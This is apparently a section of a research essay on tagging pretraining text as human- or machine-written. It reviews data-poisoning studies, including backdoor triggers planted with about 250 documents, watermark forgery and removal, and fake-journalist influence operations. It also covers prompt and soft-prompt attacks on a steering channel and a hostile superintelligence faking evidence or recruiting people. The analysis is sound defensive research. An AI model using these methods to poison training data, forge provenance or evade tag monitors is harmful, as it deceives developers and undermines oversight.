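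At that rate, someone who wanted 250 planted documents in the corpus would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers did not post on live sites, where moderators and log-in requirements would stop some attempts. Advertisements did not work, because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers save.

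If each page gets a single set of labels, a machine-written comment below a newspaper article would be labelled with the newspaper's address and, if the article passed as human-written, tagged as human too. Labelling parts of the page separately would help only if the software could recognise where the comments begin.

### Reporters who do not exist

Several editors have recently published work credited to people who do not exist. Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of such cases in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. In 2025 the magazine *Wired* discovered that a freelance journalist it knew as Margaux Blanchard was a fake, and in 2026 the *Mississippi Free Press* admitted publishing an AI-written column by an invented author. In both cases the clue was an invoice that didn't match the writer's name.

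The largest recent case was a deliberate campaign that used seven invented Western journalists. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), almost 100 articles had appeared under their names since July 2025, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that the operation originated in Iran, and that OpenAI could not establish who ran it but thought the activity was consistent with a commercial operator working for hire.

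Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that the operators had ChatGPT check drafts against an outlet's submission rules and write the email to the editor. It adds that one article reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a Florida newspaper, through a contributor service the paper had used for years, and that the publisher did not check the writer's identity. The London-based Middle East Monitor took its articles down after the report, according to VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles*. Taking articles down does not remove them from a crawl that a developer has already saved.

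News reports differ on how much of the text a machine wrote. VOA calls the articles AI-generated, while Hindustan Times describes requests to revise existing articles. An invented byline is a good reason to withhold a human-author tag, but it doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text.

Bylines of real people can be forged too. IBTimes UK's *Sacked 'Nerd in Chief' Discovers AI Hijacked His Byline* reports that Ben Touati, a games journalist whom the publisher ClickOut Media dismissed in March 2026, soon found new articles under his name, with technical tags indicating that AI had generated them. He filed a data-protection complaint, and the company moved the articles to another byline. A developer who trusted Touati's byline because of his earlier work would have tagged the new articles as human-written.

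Invented people also appear inside genuine articles. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, checked 250 articles that quoted experts in five British newspapers. In 24 cases the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was unnamed. One company admitted that its much-quoted travel writer was an "editorial byline" rather than a real person. They chose newspapers that had published such material before, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

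Creating a name, a biography and a few social media accounts takes almost no effort. Arranging to receive money under a false name is harder, which may be why invoices exposed two of the fakes. A developer could therefore give more weight to publications that pay their contributors than to those that accept unpaid opinion pieces.

### Removing and forging watermarks

Someone can forge a watermark to make a person's text look machine-written. *MarkSec* (2026) treats this false attribution as a separate kind of attack from removing a watermark so that machine text passes as human. A forger could get a rival's articles tagged as machine text, or blame a company for text that its model never wrote.

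Forging a watermark can take little training data. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained a small model on 100 pairs of human passages and watermarked rewrites. Its forgeries passed as watermarked 62.0 percent of the time against one scheme, compared with 6.0 percent for an earlier method that trained on 10,000 examples. Other schemes resist forgery better. *StealthInk* (2025), which presents a watermark designed to be hard to copy, reports that 29 percent of forgeries passed on one set of creative writing, at a threshold that wrongly accepted fewer than 10 percent of unmarked texts.

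A watermark that is hard to forge tends to be easy to remove. Some watermarks use one fixed list of green tokens, while others choose a new list based on the last few tokens of context. A fixed list is easier to learn, because an attacker can collect marked text and count which words appear too often. But it survives rewording better, because each remaining word still counts. If a paraphrase replaces 30 percent of the tokens at random, 70 percent of the original marks survive with a fixed list. If the list depends on the previous four tokens, a mark survives only when all five tokens do, which happens about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

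*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) measured the trade-off between resisting forgery and surviving paraphrasing. Attackers almost never forged watermarks that took their key from the previous few tokens, but paraphrasing removed most of the signal. Watermarks with a stable key kept most of their signal, but attackers forged them most of the time. The KeyedLex design came in between, with a forgery rate of at most 33 percent on one of the test models.

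An attacker can also start from text with a genuine watermark and change its meaning. In tests on news articles, *DualGuard* (2025) found that edits adding harmful content changed the wording only slightly more than ordinary paraphrasing did, so a watermark that survives paraphrasing will often survive a hostile edit. Checking for clumsy prose is unlikely to catch forgeries, since *DITTO* (2025) found that stronger forging did not consistently make the text worse. Choosing among several secret keys at random lowered forgery rates for all four text watermarks tested in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025).

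Watermark removal is a bigger problem than forgery for a developer who wants the human tag to cover only human-written documents. Removing a watermark lets a machine-written document receive the tag, whereas a forged one only excludes a human-written document.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that text. Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, so a signature is much stronger evidence of provenance than a byline.

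However, a valid signature shows only that a key holder made a statement, not that a person wrote the words. The signer may be lying, or a thief may have the key. A publisher's software may sign everything on its site automatically. If the outlets that published articles by the seven invented journalists had signed them, every signature would have been valid.

A person can also retype an AI system's text. The signer could then truthfully state that they had typed every word, and a recording of their keystrokes would support the claim. Retyping keeps the wording, so a detector or a watermark test might still recognise the text unless the person also reworded it. To be sure that the person composed it, somebody would have to watch them work without a machine, as in an examination hall, and nobody can do that for the web.

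A signature still helps hold someone responsible. If a developer learns that a signer has lied, it can remove the human tag from everything signed with that key. This works only with signers whose identity the developer has established, since a forger who invents a reporter can create a new key as easily as a new name.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a user could add cryptographically signed testimonials from researchers to a prompt, to convince a model that a textbook on AI alignment is real and not an April Fools' joke. But no such textbook exists yet, so no researcher has signed a testimonial for it, and the user cannot produce a valid signature on a researcher's behalf. A model able to check signatures would recognise the testimonials as fake. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point elsewhere that some features of the world are easier to check than to generate.

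### How many planted documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make a model write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

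The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training tokens. Success therefore depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The switching behavior slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling laws that differ between regimes, so the number of documents needed may not stay constant in every setting.

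None of these experiments used provenance tags, and there is good reason to expect a different result with tags. The trigger phrase appeared only in planted documents, so everything the model learned about it came from the attacker. A human tag also appears on many genuine documents. It covers 701,000 documents in the million-document crawl at the start of this section, and 250 more would change its general meaning very little.

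The result may also apply to narrow requests. If very few genuine documents combine the human tag with some obscure subject, a forger could supply nearly all the evidence about that combination, as with the trigger phrase. Researchers could test this by planting a fixed number of mislabelled machine documents on an invented subject and varying how many genuine human documents discuss it. The odds formula is a good guide if the effect depends on the ratio of forged to genuine documents, but if 250 forged documents are enough whatever the ratio, forgery is a much bigger threat than the formula implies.

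Models can also learn opinions from planted documents, which is closer to what a forger of provenance would want. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing tiny amounts of planted material that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After pretraining, the shift towards the favoured company was roughly the same across model sizes, especially with more planted text. Further training on clean instructions reduced the shift, and more so in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, while one with 709 million parameters kept under 15 percent.

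Other planted behaviour lasts longer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reviews studies in which it survived both training on example answers and training on human preferences. A base model has gone through neither stage, so Graf and colleagues' result for pretrained models is the relevant one for anyone requesting human text from a base model.

Cleaning the corpus removes the crudest attacks. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this erased gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Because a model wrote the new wording, the developer could also no longer tag those pages simply as human-written.

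### A forger who can fake anything

Hubinger and colleagues describe two limits that better checking can't remove. The first is that a sufficiently capable AI could fake any observation that a prompt relies on. Let b be the probability, according to the model, that a hostile superintelligence already exists and has arranged for the observation to appear. Let q be the probability that the observation would come about in the ordinary way. When b is small, the probability that the superintelligence is responsible is about

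b / (b + q)

Suppose b is 1 in 10,000. If the prompt describes something with an ordinary probability of 1 in 100, the probability that the superintelligence is responsible is about 1 percent. That rises to 50 percent if the ordinary probability is 1 in 10,000, and to 99 percent if it is 1 in a million.

Adding evidence to the prompt does not help against such a forger. A human tag, a trusted address and a signed endorsement each make an ordinary mislabelled document less likely, but they leave b unchanged if the forger can fake all of them, and each added detail makes q smaller. Asking for a great result in small steps, with each answer going into the next prompt, fails similarly because the improbabilities multiply. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend many separate, modest requests.

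Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends on b, the model's own estimate, so the limit could apply before any such AI exists. They think b could be quite high by the time such powerful models exist, but give no figure.

"Any observation" greatly overstates what current forgers can fake. The people in the cases above used chatbots to fake names, biographies and comments. They could not add a page to an archive that a developer had saved in 2019 or sign with a key they did not have, though a capable AI would be more likely to steal the key than to break the cryptography. For now, a forger can defeat a labelling rule that relies on easily faked signals such as bylines. For most requests, such as an ordinary recipe or news story, q is also so large that b hardly matters.

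An AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, and even a perfect labelling rule would then tag their text as human.

People already do something similar to one another. In the same report, OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a supposed think-tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. The Straits Times reports that its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and seem to have produced most of its original content. A developer would correctly tag their articles as human, although somebody else had decided what the work was for. The case shows that the method needs only money and a cover story, but it doesn't show that an AI can use it, because the hidden employers were people. An AI that could manage a large staff by email could use the same method on a larger scale, and nothing in the articles would reveal it.

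### What the defences cost

| Defence | Main cost | What a forger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer assigns every tag, using reserved tokens | Very little | Fake the evidence behind the tag |
| Hashes for listed pages | Loses pages that changed harmlessly | Plant text before the maker computes the hash |
| Delayed or randomly ordered copies | Newer text arrives later | Make edits that reviewers miss |
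| Agreement between independent signals | Fewer documents get a tag | Fake each signal in turn |
| Audited sources | Staff time, and few documents | Deceive the auditor or retype machine text |
| Old snapshots | No recent text | Use people, or older software |

The easiest defence is for the developer to assign the tags itself, and the other defences depend on it. A page's author then can't get a page tagged as human-written just by writing "human" at the top. The next section covers the separate problem of whether a user can imitate the tag in a prompt.

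Checking hashes protects completely against lapsed domains but discards a lot of good material. When Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer that saves the text during its own crawl and never downloads it again avoids this loss.

Delays require fewer resources. Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 percent of them from random vandalism, provided that attackers don't repeat edits after moderators undo them. Holding each copy for a day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90 percent of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50 percent for a five-minute hold. Neither method would catch a false claim that editors find reasonable.

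A second independent check sharply lowers the odds of an accidental error. It doesn't lower the odds of forgery in the same way, because a forger who knows about both checks can revise a text until it passes them, though this takes more work. A second check helps most when the two signals are hard to fake by the same means, such as a low detector score and a payment record. Carlini and colleagues also discuss trusting content only if it appears on many different websites. This could backfire for news, because outlets syndicate one another's articles, and some of the invented journalists' articles spread that way.

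Audits are best at confirming that an author exists. If publishers had asked for identification, they would probably have stopped all seven invented journalists. An audit can't easily show that a real author wrote without AI. The *Port St. Joe Star* relied on a service it had good reason to trust.

Old snapshots protect best against machine text, because no forger can add to a copy the developer has already saved. Hubinger and colleagues also consider training only on old data to lower b, since the model would then have to judge how likely it was that a hostile superintelligence existed at that earlier time. They expect such a model to be much less competitive because it would lack recent data.

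If the developer also trains on newer text but asks only about the past, the training data can contradict the prompt. For example, a model trained on text up to 2022 might be asked to continue from a nuclear war in 2020. Its training data shows that no such war took place, so it might treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive AI had tampered with the record.

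## Whether a tag holds against the prompt and later training

Even when the developer has labelled every training document correctly, the rest of a prompt can weaken a tag's effect. In most designs the model reads the tag and the text as one stream of tokens, so the other text can counteract the tag, whether or not anyone intends it. A user who wants human-sounding text might paste in a chatbot's summary, or describe a kind of document that machines mostly wrote in the training data. The model's own earlier sentences can have the same effect. Later training can also weaken a tag, because developers usually turn a base model into an assistant that speaks as an AI.

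### What reserved tokens fix

Reserved tokens, or reserved markers like those of Fan and colleagues, stop people from typing a working tag. This matters most when an application feeds outside text to the model. With plain-string tags, a web page could contain "Author: machine", leaving two contradictory tags in the context. The application can also delete anything resembling a tag from outside text before the model reads it.

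Neither measure changes what the model can infer from the text itself. If a prompt begins with a genuine human tag, followed by a blog post that ends "Here is what the chatbot told me:", the most likely continuation is a chatbot's answer. This is consistent with the tag, since people do publish such posts. To prevent it, the developer would have to tag quoted passages separately in training, as Dearnaley proposes for his AI characters. Reserved tokens also depend on the software around the model, which anyone running an open-weight model can change to insert any token.

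*Steerable by Design* explains the underlying weakness using the sum over possible sources from the first section. A model that isn't given the source f has to estimate it from the context, as p(f | context), so whoever writes the context controls the estimate. If the model was trained on Wikipedia and Reddit pages, a few Reddit-like sentences in the context could be enough to make it write like Reddit. If the model receives f as an input, its prediction no longer depends on this estimate.

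That holds only if f is always right. If some authorship labels are wrong, a good predictor still has to estimate whether this one is, and the prompt affects that estimate. So even if nobody could forge the tag, the probability of a machine author would still be the 96 percent calculated earlier for a prompt that machines produce 1,000 times as often as people.

### A separate channel for the tag

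*Steerable by Design* takes the tags out of the token stream. An encoder processes only the tags, while a decoder predicts the next token of the text, like an ordinary language model. Every decoder layer uses the encoder's output, but the encoder receives no input from the decoder, so the text cannot change what the encoder has computed.

The tags come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a subject or a style. The researchers prepared the tags in four steps:

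1. They split each document into segments of about 256 tokens, ran Google's Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters on each segment separately, and recorded which of 65,536 features were active.
2. They kept 16,261 features, dropping those that were too rare, too common or hard to interpret. An OpenAI model judged the quality, and the researchers agreed with about 80 percent of the 150 judgements they checked.
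3. They merged features with similar descriptions and chose the groups that best covered the corpus, which left 844 units.
4. For each segment, they gave the encoder between 1 and 48 units that were present in the text and up to 48 that were absent. The numbers varied at random so that the model would not depend on a fixed count.

The researchers also spliced the training data by cutting it at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffling the continuations, so an article about bees might turn into a page about tax law. The earlier text is then a poor guide to the next segment, which pushes the model to rely on the tags. At each cut, the absent units were those in the original continuation.

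Mancelle-3B has 3 billion parameters and trained for nearly ten passes over 54 billion tokens of educational web text. Mancelle-400M has 412 million parameters and trained for more than one pass over 9.8 billion tokens.

During generation, the next segment does not exist yet, so the model predicts its units and passes them to the encoder. A user steers by mixing in the units for a chosen concept or replacing the predictions completely. At partial strength, a hostile prompt could influence the predicted units and so reach the channel indirectly. The researchers acknowledge this weakness but expect that exploiting it would require access to the model's internals. Their attack tests provide little evidence about this route because they used full strength, at which the user's concept alone determines the units for the reply.

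### How much steering survived

In the tests, each model had to follow an instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept. For example, when Mancelle-3B had to explain the price of Kobe beef with the concept of loans and mortgages, it compared the beef to a blue-chip stock. An OpenAI model scored the concept's presence in each reply from 0 to 2, and unsteered replies scored about 0.3. Human raters' scores matched the judge's 60 percent of the time and one another's 54 percent of the time, so small differences mean little.

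The researchers then tried to remove the concept by adding material after the instruction. An automated search proposed up to eight rewordings per concept, and a separate attacker model was trained with reinforcement learning to find additions that worked. A stronger test used soft prompts, which are sequences of numbers that need not match any real words. An attacker with access to the model's internals can optimise these directly. The table gives average scores over 50 concepts.

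| Model and steering method | Before | After search | After trained attacker | After soft prompt | Concepts broken by trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 | 2 of 37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction in prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 37 of 39 |
| SmolLM3 3B, instruction in prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 36 of 38 |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a concept in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 21 of 47 |

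The "before" scores come from the search test, and scores in the other tests differed from them by up to 0.05. A concept counted as broken if its score fell by at least half a point while the reply stayed about as fluent. The last column includes only concepts that the method initially steered well.

Mancelle-3B kept 92 percent of its concept score after the search, compared with 26 percent for Qwen and 19 percent for SmolLM3, whose replies then looked unsteered. The Pythia model is a fairer comparison because it had trained on the same steered conversations, with the concept written into the prompt. It followed the concept more strongly than Mancelle-3B both before and after the search. Mancelle-3B did better only under the stronger attacks, which suggests that a signal in the token stream can withstand moderate attacks if the model has trained enough to follow it.

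The channel failed against attacks that used the model's internals. In Mancelle-3B, each token also feeds vectors directly into 14 layers. When the researchers let the soft prompt set these vectors freely, the score fell from 1.33 to 0.38. The vectors lay far outside the range that real words produce, so typed text could not have supplied them. The researchers also subtracted the concept's direction from the model's internal activity, which removed 39 percent of the concept score while the reply stayed reasonably fluent. The same attack removed only 11 to 16 percent from the two models that followed an instruction in the prompt. A separate channel therefore protects a model that people can use only through a company's service much better than one whose parameters anyone can download.

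Mancelle-3B differs from its rivals in having tags throughout pretraining, a separate channel and spliced data, and the experiments do not show which of these made the difference. The best-controlled comparison was between Mancelle-400M and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same source text. After the attacks that worked through the input, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83 with any steering method. But the ordinary model had seen no tags in pretraining. A model that saw the same units as reserved tokens in its text would show how much the separate channel matters, and the researchers did not train one. Compared with a small model trained without splicing, splicing increased steering at full strength by about 12 percent but made no clear difference to robustness against the automated search.

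### What the channel costs and what it leaves open

On a combined score for knowledge, reasoning, coding and spelling, Mancelle-3B got 0.317, the comparable Pythia model 0.338 and Qwen, which had trained on far more text, 0.431. The researchers attribute the gap with Pythia to training Mancelle on the same data nearly ten times. Repetition is a less convincing explanation for the smaller model, which scored 0.154 against 0.221 for the ordinary model, because both had gone through their data between two and three times. An ordinary model with the same decoder and no encoder also did better, at 0.213, so the small model seems to have lost ability when nobody supplied its tags.

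Annotation took only 5 to 10 percent of the compute budget because the researchers labelled a small corpus and reused it. Labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as pretraining. A human-or-machine tag would probably take less compute, since it needs one detector score per segment and no dictionary of features.

The reported tests did not cover whether a human or a machine wrote the text. The concepts were mostly subjects, such as rental services or ecology, and a model can bring in a subject without changing its assumptions about the author. Gemma also derives the units from the text, so they cannot carry facts that the text does not reveal, such as the date a crawler saved the page. A developer could add authorship units to the same encoder and set them from outside records, but nobody has shown that these would steer as well as subject units.

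Wording could also matter. When the researchers described in a sentence what a reply should avoid, the model moved towards it, whereas reversing the signs of the concept's own units moved it away. In a system that turns sentences into units, a request for text that is "not machine-written" might therefore push the model towards machine-written text.

Splicing puts human text after machine text, which is rare in ordinary documents, but it would not remove the prompt's effect on predicted authorship. Suppose a developer tagged each segment of the earlier crawl as human or machine, with the same error rates, and spliced 15 percent of the boundaries. When a human tag follows a prompt that machines produce 1,000 times as often as people, the probability that a machine wrote the next segment would fall from 96 to 30 percent. But a perfect predictor would usually change the subject there, because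 the human tag would probably mark a splice. Only about 1 percent of its continuations would be human text that carries on the prompt's work.

Mancelle-3B doesn't behave like this, since its steered replies mostly followed their instructions (1.79 out of 2). It had also trained on unspliced conversations by then. To teach a model to stay on subject as a human author, a developer would need many documents in which a person really continues from machine text, such as human replies to chatbot posts.

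### When the prompt looks like a prompt

An unusual prompt may look to a predictor more like a prompt than a real document. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training text very likely contains prompts that people wrote for language models. If a prompt has a human tag, a future date and the title of a breakthrough, the best explanation may be that somebody is trying to extract a prediction. The model might then continue the prompt as a person would.

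A human tag offers no protection here, because it correctly marks the prompt as written by a person. The model could just as well predict the machine-written answer that followed a published prompt. Accurate tags on each segment would make that continuation less likely, but a single human tag on a page with both prompt and answer would not.

One remedy is to make prompts look like real documents. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding addresses and dates like those in the training data, or training a second model to distinguish prompts from real documents and using only the prompts it classifies as real. They doubt that any disguise will work, because a model could easily check some things that nobody can write into a prompt, such as the unknown factors of a certain very large number.

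Hubinger and colleagues put more hope in a model that can tell it is being prompted but still predicts what its training data would show if the prompt were real. They accept false tags in prompts on the same condition. If the training tags were genuine, such a model would still predict what a person wrote after a human tag, even though nobody collected or labelled the user's prompt. They consider this outcome plausible but are quite uncertain about it.

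False tags in prompts can also lead to false tags in training data. If a human-authorship tag in a prompt makes a model write more like a human, a detector is more likely to mistake the output for human text. If users publish that output, the next crawl may include it with a human tag. A developer can record its own model's outputs and remove them, but it has no such record for other companies' models.

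Hubinger and colleagues found signs that a model judges whether a text is genuine. They asked a GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper excerpts with different dates were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a story about midterm elections in years without them. This is weak evidence from an early assistant-style model, but it suggests that an implausible date could lead a model to treat the rest of a prompt, including a correctly placed human tag, as fiction.

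They expect AI companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons, since a model that only continues its users' questions is of little use. Assistant training largely solves it by teaching the model to answer, and it also establishes who is speaking.

### After assistant training

Assistant training shows the model many conversations in which the reply is in the voice of an AI system, so the marker that opens the assistant's turn becomes very strong evidence that an AI is speaking. If a user adds a human tag to request a human-written essay, the tag has to outweigh the conversation format, which in training always came with an AI speaker.

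Labelling these conversations truthfully could make things worse, because people wrote many of the example replies used to train early assistants. If those replies carried a human tag, the model would learn that human-tagged text can be written in an AI's voice. A machine tag would fit the style of the replies but be false about who wrote them. If the developer left the conversations untagged, the model would get no practice with either tag during this stage.

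The best evidence that a pretraining tag survives later training comes from the harm tag of Maini and colleagues. They trained the model on conversations, a small share of which carried the tag, and then on school mathematics, a step that often weakens safety training. They measured the 8.4 percent compliance rate reported earlier after both stages.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* varied the starting point more carefully, introducing the tag and the other safety measures at the beginning of pretraining or after 20 or 60 percent of it. With the search method that reads the tag, models that had these measures from the beginning were the safest, both as base models and after conversation training and the mathematics training. With ordinary sampling, a later start often worked better. The tag's value for steering therefore seems to depend on early exposure,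 at least in models with 1.7 billion parameters.

*Steerable by Design* also ran its 3B tests after conversation training, so its channel survived that stage. To preserve the channel, the researchers had another model write replies around a random concept in about 29 percent of the conversations, and they gave the encoder the matching units. They discarded 12 percent of the replies written this way because the concept had changed the answer to a question with one correct answer.

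In both of the studies that describe their conversation data in this detail, the developer kept using the tags during later training. Neither reports what happens to a tag that appears throughout pretraining and never again, as would be the case if a company added authorship tags to its pretraining data and changed nothing else. The closest result is that web addresses still steered the MeCo models after a final stage without tags, but that stage was ordinary pretraining on web pages. Gao and colleagues say they did not study how their tags interact with post-training. *Step 3.5 Flash* is a rare large-scale case of metadata in pretraining. It used strings that gave the type of content, language, domain and source, but the stated purpose of these strings was more efficient learning.

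These experiments all stop at training on example text, so they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because most current assistants go through a lot of it. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well, and if the scoring ignores the tag, the model could learn to write in the same rewarded style after both human and machine tags. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the earlier model's probabilities, which should slow this change. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training with this penalty can act like a very long prompt, which narrows the model's predictions without replacing them. If so, a tag could keep some of its meaning, but they are unsure whether this comparison holds for models trained on human ratings.

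Until someone tests this, it is safer to request human text from a copy of the base model saved before assistant training. Users would have to write their requests as the beginnings of documents, since a base model doesn't follow instructions.

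## Reading which author the model expects

If a model has learned to predict its tags, a developer can check at any point in a text how much probability the model assigns to "human" and to "machine". Unlike a detector, which can only judge existing text, this check works before the model has written anything, so it can show that a request for a human author is likely to fail.

### Metadata at random points

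Hubinger and colleagues describe a layout for this in a footnote and credit it to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. The developer inserts blocks of metadata at random points in the training documents. A reserved token opens each block, the document's address and date follow in random order, and a closing tag ends the block. A user can then add the opening token to any text and read the model's probabilities for what comes next.

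The metadata blocks need to be at random points because a model that sees tags only at the start of documents learns how common each tag is, but not how to estimate it from text. If the tags came only at the end, the model would learn to estimate them from complete documents but not from partial ones. Randomizing the order of the fields lets the user ask for any field first. If the date always followed the address, the model would learn to predict dates only when given an address, and a user who wanted the date alone would have to average over every possible address. Authorship could be another field, with the value "human" or "machine".

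The opening token also makes the probabilities easier to interpret. A value has to follow it, so the probabilities of "human" and "machine" add up to 1. Maini and colleagues inserted their harm tag without an opening token, at about 5 percent of positions in harmful text. A perfect predictor that was certain a passage was harmful would therefore give the tag a probability of only about 5 percent at each position, and a probability of 2 percent would mean a 40 percent chance of harm. This doesn't affect their search method, which only ranks candidates.

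The user should take the reading on a copy of the text, because a block left in the prompt would steer the output. The copy should also leave out the human tag used to make the request. If every block in a training document states the same author, the model learns to repeat the first block in the second, so it will predict "human" after a human tag almost regardless of the prompt.

Tagging each segment separately reduces this problem, because the tagged author can then change within a page. A block at the start of a segment also gives a more useful reading, because it predicts who will write the next passage. If a person's blog post is about to quote a chatbot, the page would correctly get a human reading and the next segment a machine reading.

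### A prompt that becomes more demanding

Suppose a developer trains a model with such blocks on the earlier crawl, which is 30 percent machine-written and labelled by a detector that misses 5 percent of machine documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones. A user then builds up a prompt in four steps, each making the whole prompt ten times more typical of machines. The table gives the probability of the machine tag when the prompt has no human tag, and the probability of a machine author when the user puts a human tag in front of it.

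| Prompt so far | Machine tag, perfect labels | Machine tag, labels with errors | Machine author after a human tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of a mathematics note | 30.0% | 29.9% | 2% |
| Adds a polished abstract | 81.1% | 77.4% | 18% |
| Adds a surprising new theorem | 97.7% | 92.9% | 69% |
| Adds a long proof without a mistake | 99.8% | 94.8% | 96% |

With imperfect labels, the reading can't rise above 95 percent, because the model learns to predict the label that the developer's rule would attach, and that rule puts a human tag on 5 percent of machine documents. If m is the probability of a machine author, and e and d are the shares of machine and human documents with the wrong tag, the probability of the machine tag is

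t = (1 − e)m + d(1 − m)

A developer who knows e and d can solve this for m and then get the last column from the odds formula. But the reading hardly changes between the last two rows, while the chance of failure rises from 69 to 96 percent. An error of two percentage points in the reading would hide that increase. The reading therefore works better as an early warning on moderately demanding prompts than as a measure of risk on very demanding ones.

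These numbers assume a perfect predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether real models follow the same trend. Researchers would give a model an expert and an amateur demonstration of the same task and count how often it attributes each to an AI. They would then check whether its answers match the tasks that machines currently do better than people. The experiment needs no tags, so researchers could run it on existing models.

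### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

A model can also reveal a text's likely source without ever having learned to predict a tag. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, did this with their control codes. To find the likely source of a text x, they put each domain code c in front of it in turn, calculated how probable the model made the text, and ranked the domains by

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

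where p(c) is the weight given to a domain before seeing the text. Using each domain's real share of the training data favoured the largest domains too heavily, so they gave every domain the same weight.

The results were often sensible. The model attributed the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet to Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and a complaint about a landlord's lawsuit to a legal advice forum. But the method was sensitive to tiny changes. For "Global warming is a lie." the top two sources were forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the top source was a forum for simple explanations, and the conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three. Keskar and colleagues caution that the ranking shows how much each code influences a text, not whether the text is true.

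In longer texts, the problem is that small errors add up. Suppose a model's average penalty per token on a 1,000-token page is 0.005 lower after a machine tag than after a human tag. The total difference is 5, which multiplies the odds of a machine author by e⁵, or about 148. But 0.005 is about 0.2 percent of a typical penalty per token, so a slight flaw in how the model handles either tag could produce a confident wrong answer.

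For authorship, the method needs only two runs, one after each tag. The starting weights should reflect the share of the corpus that machines wrote, because that share is part of the evidence. If machines wrote 30 percent of the corpus and a prompt is ten times as likely after the machine tag as after the human tag, the chance of a machine author is 81 percent. Equal weights would give 91 percent.

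### Tags that the loss leaves out

Gao and colleagues masked the tag in the loss to avoid a slight drop in results, and many other developers mask it too. This rules out the direct reading, because such a model's tag probabilities don't reliably estimate a text's source. Some developers don't mask metadata. *PatentTransformer-2* (2020), for example, treats the structural metadata of patents as ordinary tokens when training a GPT-2 model.

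Including an authorship tag in the loss may do little harm. A web address takes several tokens that are hard to predict, whereas a tag with two values adds almost nothing to a page's total loss. Gao and colleagues did not test such a tag, and they give no figures for the harm from addresses. A developer could also mask the tag at the start of a document, where it serves as a request, and include only later blocks in the loss.

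*Steerable by Design* predicts the next segment's features with an output layer separate from the one that predicts tokens, and gives the feature layer's part of the loss a weight of only 0.1. A model could predict authorship the same way, without any change to its ordinary vocabulary.

A developer who includes some tags in the loss can both read the model's expected author directly from a metadata block and infer it with Bayes' rule. A perfect predictor would give the same answer both ways. If the two answers differ substantially on the same text, at least one is wrong, and the developer can detect the error without knowing who wrote the text.

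### Watching a tag during generation

Dearnaley proposes a continuous version of the check for tags that mark bad behaviour, such as deceit. At each token, the software records the forbidden tag's probability, then sets it to zero so that the model can't produce the tag. The record shows how close the model came to switching into the forbidden kind of text, including when a hostile prompt was pushing it there. If the probability rises, the software can alert someone, end the conversation, or go back some distance and generate the passage again.

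The closest tested method is the search by Maini and colleagues, which discards candidates with a high harm-tag probability. They tried inserting the tag at 3, 5 and 10 percent of positions, and 5 percent gave the lowest compliance with harmful requests. This is evidence that a tag's probability is useful information about what a model is about to write, though the tag marked harm, not authorship.

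A monitor for machine authorship would check a tag many times in one output, so false alarms would be common. If it wrongly raised an alarm after 1 percent of human-like sentences, and these errors were independent, about 40 percent of outputs with 50 such sentences would trigger at least one false alarm. Requiring the reading to stay high over several sentences would reduce false alarms but make the monitor slower to react.

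Choosing among finished outputs has a different drawback. If a user generates 100 essays and keeps the one with the lowest machine reading, that essay may just have the style that best hides its source. This becomes more likely as the user compares more outputs.

### Checking the reading against the writing

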